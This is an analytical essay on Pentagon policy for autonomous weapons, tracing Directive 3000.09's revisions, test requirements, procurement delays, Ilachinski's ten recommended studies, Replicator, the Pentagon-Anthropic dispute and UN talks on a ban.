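The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. The new version runs to 24 pages, up from 15, and includes a flowchart for officials and a working group to support the review, but Breaking Defense reported that it set no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agreed that the revision did not radically change it.

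The Department of Defense has changed its wording on testing in a way that bears on Ilachinski's argument. In 2012, tests and training had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. In the policy section of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), they only have to provide "sufficient confidence", although the section on testing still uses "ensure". The glossary adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The newer wording is more realistic about what testing can achieve. But the directive gives no figure for either phrase and leaves an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

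Before the military fields a weapon that uses AI, testers must now verify that the AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it with new data quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in good time. Fast reprogramming helps with a fault that recurs, but it cannot undo the harm from the first mistaken strike. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. These requirements are close to the continuous testing that the working group wanted in 2015.

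Elsewhere, the Department of Defense loosened the rules. It added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It removed a specific rule against semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms choosing new targets if they lose contact with their operators, though a weapon designed to do that would now count as autonomous. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from the requirements that can be waived, but a separate provision still requires that review.

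Under the new definitions, choosing a type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't count as selecting a target, which settles a question Ilachinski left open. The Harpy, which its users send after enemy radars in general, would therefore be autonomous. A fire-and-forget missile is harder to classify. It counts as semi-autonomous if the operator's tactics make it likely that, when its seeker switches on, the only targets in view are ones the operator chose. Identical missiles could therefore be classified differently depending on how their crews use them, so testing the hardware alone could not determine whether a missile is semi-autonomous.

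### Test policy since 2024

In December 2024 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, issued a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The following May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office's work on autonomous weapons was becoming more demanding at the time. Under the 2023 directive, its staff are supposed to oversee test standards for these weapons, judge whether the weapons under their oversight have met them, and decide what data the services collect after the first operational trials.

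Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The House Armed Services Committee also wants to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that only proposes targets to people.

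On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) combines faster adoption of AI with a demand for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The working group had said that nobody could test this exhaustively. The order also called for standard test methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range. A range would help with one of the gaps the working group identified in 2015, the Pentagon's lack of places to test systems that learn.

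Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also worried that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* recounts that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had already argued that the most advanced AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use such models inside autonomous weapons.

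The update was due on 3 September 2026. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the new version as pending. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 text is the latest version known to be in force.

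## The ten recommended studies and what followed

Testing was only one of the things that Ilachinski thought the Pentagon had to put right. He identified four gaps:

- pace: commercial and academic laboratories innovate much faster than the Pentagon's procurement process assumes;
- unpredictability: the Pentagon underrates how erratically autonomous systems may behave, especially alongside one another, and does not test for it;
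- framework: specialists share no agreed way of describing autonomy, or an operator's trust in it;
- concepts: engineers design systems separately from the officers who write concepts of operations, the plans for how a force will use them.

Because of the last gap, planners tend to use drones in plans written for crewed vehicles, which keeps human limits that drones don't have. Under this heading, Ilachinski also complained that procurement brings in AI too slowly, which repeats the point made in the gap about pace. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* leaves out the repetition.

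### How slow was procurement?

Ilachinski supports the claim about pace with two averages. Pentagon programmes take 91 months, or 7.6 years, to get from an analysis of alternatives, in which officials compare ways of meeting a need, to a first usable capability. Even information technology programmes take 81 months. In roughly that time, he points out, AI researchers went from early experiments in 2009 with deep learning on graphics processors to beating a Go champion. He also puts the technology cycle at about two years and staff rotation at three, so a typical programme would span nearly four technology cycles and two or three staff rotations.

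He has misread the larger figure, which is the average for 32 major automated information systems in the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Policies and Procedures for the Acquisition of Information Technology* (2009). Both his averages are therefore for information technology and do not show how long it takes to acquire a drone or a ship. The 81-month average also appears in *Report New IT Acquisition Process*, where the Pentagon official Beth McGrath says she expects to cut it to 18 months.

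Nearly half of the 91 months passed before development began. Officials spent 14 months on the analysis of alternatives and 29 on an economic analysis. Development then took 40 months and operational testing took 5. The Defense Science Board does not itemise the other three.

This weakens the case for analysts as go-betweens, because much of the delay arose inside the Pentagon, where better communication with industry would not have helped. The Board describes a command system, the Net Enabled Command Capability, that used standard commercial technology. Its managers submitted an assessment of whether the technology was ready, but more than a year and three attempts later, nobody had approved the assessment. Congress then took $119 million from the programme's budget, and the Pentagon's own budget analysts took another $270 million.

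The comparison with Go also favours the companies, because DeepMind had to win a match, whereas a military programme has to deliver equipment that ordinary units can operate and repair. But it does show how easily a requirement can become outdated while a programme works through its stages. The Board's remedy was to release software in useful portions about every 18 months and keep the conventional process for systems that need substantial new hardware, though an autonomous drone may need both approaches.

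### The ten studies

Ilachinski recommended ten studies. The right-hand column matches them to the gaps by subject.

| | Recommended study | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a dialogue between commercial developers and the Pentagon, with analysts as go-betweens | Pace |
| 2 | Develop a usable framework for autonomy, building on ALFUS and the Defense Science Board's alternative | Framework |
| 3 | Devise measures of how well autonomous systems perform, for everyone from developers to troops | Framework |
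| 4 | Use multi-agent models to explore and design the behaviour of autonomous systems | Unpredictability |
| 5 | Use wargames to develop new concepts of operations | Concepts |
| 6 | Create test standards suited to autonomous systems | Unpredictability |
| 7 | Study how people and machines can share information, decisions and command | Framework (trust) |
| 8 | Work out how to fit autonomous systems into existing forces, including whether to buy many simple vehicles or a few complex ones | Concepts |
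| 9 | Find out whether autonomy makes a force easier or harder to jam and hack | None |
| 10 | Examine what ethical objections, or a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would mean for operations | None |

A CNA flyer about the study lists twelve recommendations, up from Ilachinski's original ten. One addition is to examine uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. The other is to assess what data the military would need to train its machines, an obvious omission from the original list.

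### Simulating a swarm before building it

The modelling proposal depends on robots being able to run the same rules as the agents in a simulation. In a multi-agent model of infantry combat, the analyst guesses which rules soldiers follow, and real soldiers may not follow them. If analysts find rules that work for simulated robots, engineers can install them in real ones, so the model becomes part of the design.

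Ilachinski wants to use such models to find rules for swarms. He would also use them to see how sensitive a swarm is to its surroundings, which command arrangements suit it and how control changes as it grows. He does not lay out a procedure, but a small study might go like this:

1. Give each simulated drone three rules, for staying together, keeping apart and heading for the target, and allow ten strengths for each rule. That makes 1,000 combinations.
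2. Run every combination 200 times from random starting positions, and record how often the swarm reaches the target without splitting.
3. Take the best few combinations and repeat the runs with stronger wind, failing radios and an enemy who shoots back.

The second step takes 200,000 runs, or about 56 hours at one second each. If a combination makes the swarm split in 2% of runs, 200 runs have a 98% chance of showing a split. If the swarm splits only once in 10,000 runs, that chance falls to about 2%. The method can therefore expose common surprises early, while they are easy to fix, but it can't reliably rule out rare ones.

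Analysts know the drones' rules exactly but still have to guess at the weather, the radio links and the enemy. Ilachinski is recommending his own speciality and cites his own book and models in support. That is no reason to reject the proposal, which is the most concrete of the ten, but he doesn't compare it with other ways of designing a swarm.

### Trying out new ways to fight

In a wargame, people play the commanders on opposing sides and umpires decide what their moves achieve. Players can think of responses that nobody has programmed into a simulation. For example, a planner who replaces a patrol aircraft with drones may keep the old route, but a player with a hundred cheap drones might use half of them as decoys, and an opponent might learn to ignore the decoys.

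Ilachinski wants games to be used to develop concepts of operations of this kind, find ways to counter an enemy's autonomous weapons and explore trust between people and machines. He suggests three uses for swarms that have no close equivalent among crewed systems: a massed guided munition, a surveillance network that fills its own gaps and a jammer spread over many vehicles.

He also reports a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for procurement officials to use wargames, exercises and competitions to spot promising technology before anyone writes a formal requirement. They would then buy small numbers of several prototypes and try them before making a decision. The proposal aims to shorten the 43 months that programmes spent on analysis before development.

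A game cannot establish that a new concept works, though. The umpire has to decide whether the swarm finds its target, and if swarms are as unpredictable as Ilachinski says, the umpire doesn't know. Ilachinski lists the two studies separately, but it would make sense to run them together, because the simulations could supply some of those answers.

### What would a ban rule out?

For the study of a ban, Ilachinski wants analysts to examine the arguments about accountability, legality and liability, and then work out which missions a ban or a set of limits would constrain. He takes no position on whether there should be one.

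The effects of a ban would depend largely on its wording. In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". That wording would probably allow the supervised Phalanx gun but prohibit the Harpy. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would prohibit both. For each mission affected, analysts would have to estimate how much time, how many staff and what radio links, which an enemy can jam, would be needed to put a person back in control. They would also have to consider what would happen if the enemy ignored the ban.

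The legal part begins with four principles of the law of armed conflict: military necessity, distinction, proportionality and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, no rule specifically forbids autonomy in weapons, and homing munitions can reduce the risk to civilians. The difficulty Ilachinski raises is that each principle calls for a judgement that someone would have to write into software.

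Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol.

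A programmer can easily write "attack only if both conditions are true", but determining whether they are true is hard. A neural network may recognise a school with 99% confidence, but whether the school has become a military objective depends on who is using it that day and what an attack would gain. A tank is much easier to judge because it is nearly always a military objective. Ilachinski's objection is therefore strongest for weapons that search for targets among civilians and weak for those that attack only radars or warships.

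Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Ilachinski discusses it mainly by describing roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor," a two-step algorithm. It first blocks any attack that breaks a legal constraint or that the weapon's orders do not require. It then searches the remaining options for one that satisfies the constraints and keeps civilian harm low relative to the target's military importance.

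Suppose that a weapon has two ways to attack a command post. One has a 90% chance of success and an expected toll of four civilian deaths, and the other a 70% chance and an expected toll of one. If V is the number of civilian deaths that destroying the post would justify, the options score:

0.9V − 4 and 0.7V − 1

The scores are equal when V is 15. The software picks the less deadly attack if V is between about 1.4 and 15, and the deadlier one if V is above 15. If V is below about 1.4, it should not attack at all. The law does not specify a value for V, and a commander who entered one would have made the decisive judgement before the weapon detected the target.

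Arkin replies that people judge badly too. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers reported mistreating non-combatants. A robot feels no anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. This is a good argument against expecting machines to be perfect, but it doesn't show that robots would do better than people. Arkin compares autonomous weapons to driverless cars, whose makers can count crashes per mile on public roads. Nobody has a similar record for weapons that choose human targets, and Arkin himself considered it too early to say whether his governor would work.

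### Who took up the report?

The report has had little documented influence, most of it within CNA. CNA created a Center for Autonomy and AI, directed by Larry Lewis, citing the expected effect of these technologies on warfare. The centre's publication list on the CNA website includes several studies close to the ten recommended. One uses lessons from American operations to argue for a broader idea of human control over force, and another covers what the United States should expect from arms control talks. A third examines how uncrewed vessels and aircraft might escalate a confrontation at sea.

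CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) examines common fears about these weapons. A later CNA memorandum comes closer to the tenth recommendation. It turns ethical concerns into questions that procurement staff can use to write requirements and commanders can use as a checklist. CNA kept studying the subject, though it might well have done so without Ilachinski's list.

The report drew little visible response outside CNA. Ilachinski's CNA biography lists two press mentions in 2017, in Scout and Breaking Defense, and the Breaking Defense headline is about DeepMind's latest Go program. No public Pentagon decision is known to credit the report, though officials may have used it privately, since Ilachinski wrote it for them.

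In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, the media scholar Patrick Crogan attacks this kind of military forecasting but doesn't mention Ilachinski. His main target is *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 CNAS report by Paul Scharre. Crogan complains that Scharre's animations of future battles contain no villages, farmers or other civilians, and that the report hardly discusses how to tell civilians from fighters. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Ilachinski, who spends some 20 pages on law and ethics, but it would apply to a wargame with no civilians on the map.

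Crogan also objects that if robots do most of the fighting, soldiers will lose the experience that teaches them to judge who is an enemy and when to hold fire. This objection does apply to Ilachinski, who asks how operators can keep pace with machines but not how they would keep the skill to overrule them.

### Replicator and faster buying

The Pentagon's move towards commercial technology began before 2017 with its Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, and continued afterwards. Ilachinski wondered whether the office would survive the change of administration. It did, and in 2018 it dropped "Experimental" from its name.

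The unit later ran much of Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. She wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems in service within 18 to 24 months, about a quarter of Ilachinski's 91 months. By August 2025 the armed forces had received hundreds. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and started a separate programme, Drone Dominance, in which companies compete in trials for orders of small attack drones.

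Replicator saved time partly by choosing drones that companies had already developed, such as the Switchblade 600 loitering munition. This suggests that the early stages of procurement caused much of the delay. Swarms may still take longer to obtain, because drones from different makers also need software to work together, and the Pentagon had to hire other companies to write it.

### When the supplier objects

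Ilachinski assumed that commercial developers and the Pentagon mainly needed to understand each other better. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a hard test of that assumption. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026.

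The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). A court in California had already found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

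Anthropic and the military knew what each other wanted but disagreed about who should decide how the military uses a commercial model. A go-between cannot settle that disagreement by explaining one side to the other. Anthropic argued in part that such models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so the supplier was warning the buyer much as Ilachinski had. One company's refusal does not mean that the whole industry will refuse, and many companies were willing to sell to Replicator.

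Ilachinski had evidence that ethical objections might obstruct the Pentagon's dialogue with commercial laboratories. He lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, among those who signed the 2015 call for a ban. Both led laboratories of the kind he wanted the Pentagon to approach. But he treats commercial dialogue and ethical objections as separate studies and never considers this risk.

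### The UN talks

When Ilachinski finished his report, the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had just set up a formal group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought the group's 2017 meetings might lead to guidelines, regulations or a ban. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. The principles do not bind states or prohibit any weapon.

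In 2023 the member states told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that most others want. In the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, 166 states backed further consultations in December 2024 and three, including Russia, voted against.

The experts' mandate ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026, whose outcome is unconfirmed. An analyst taking up the tenth recommendation would therefore still have to study several possible bans, starting with whether each would cover weapons that some countries' armed forces already use, such as the Harpy.
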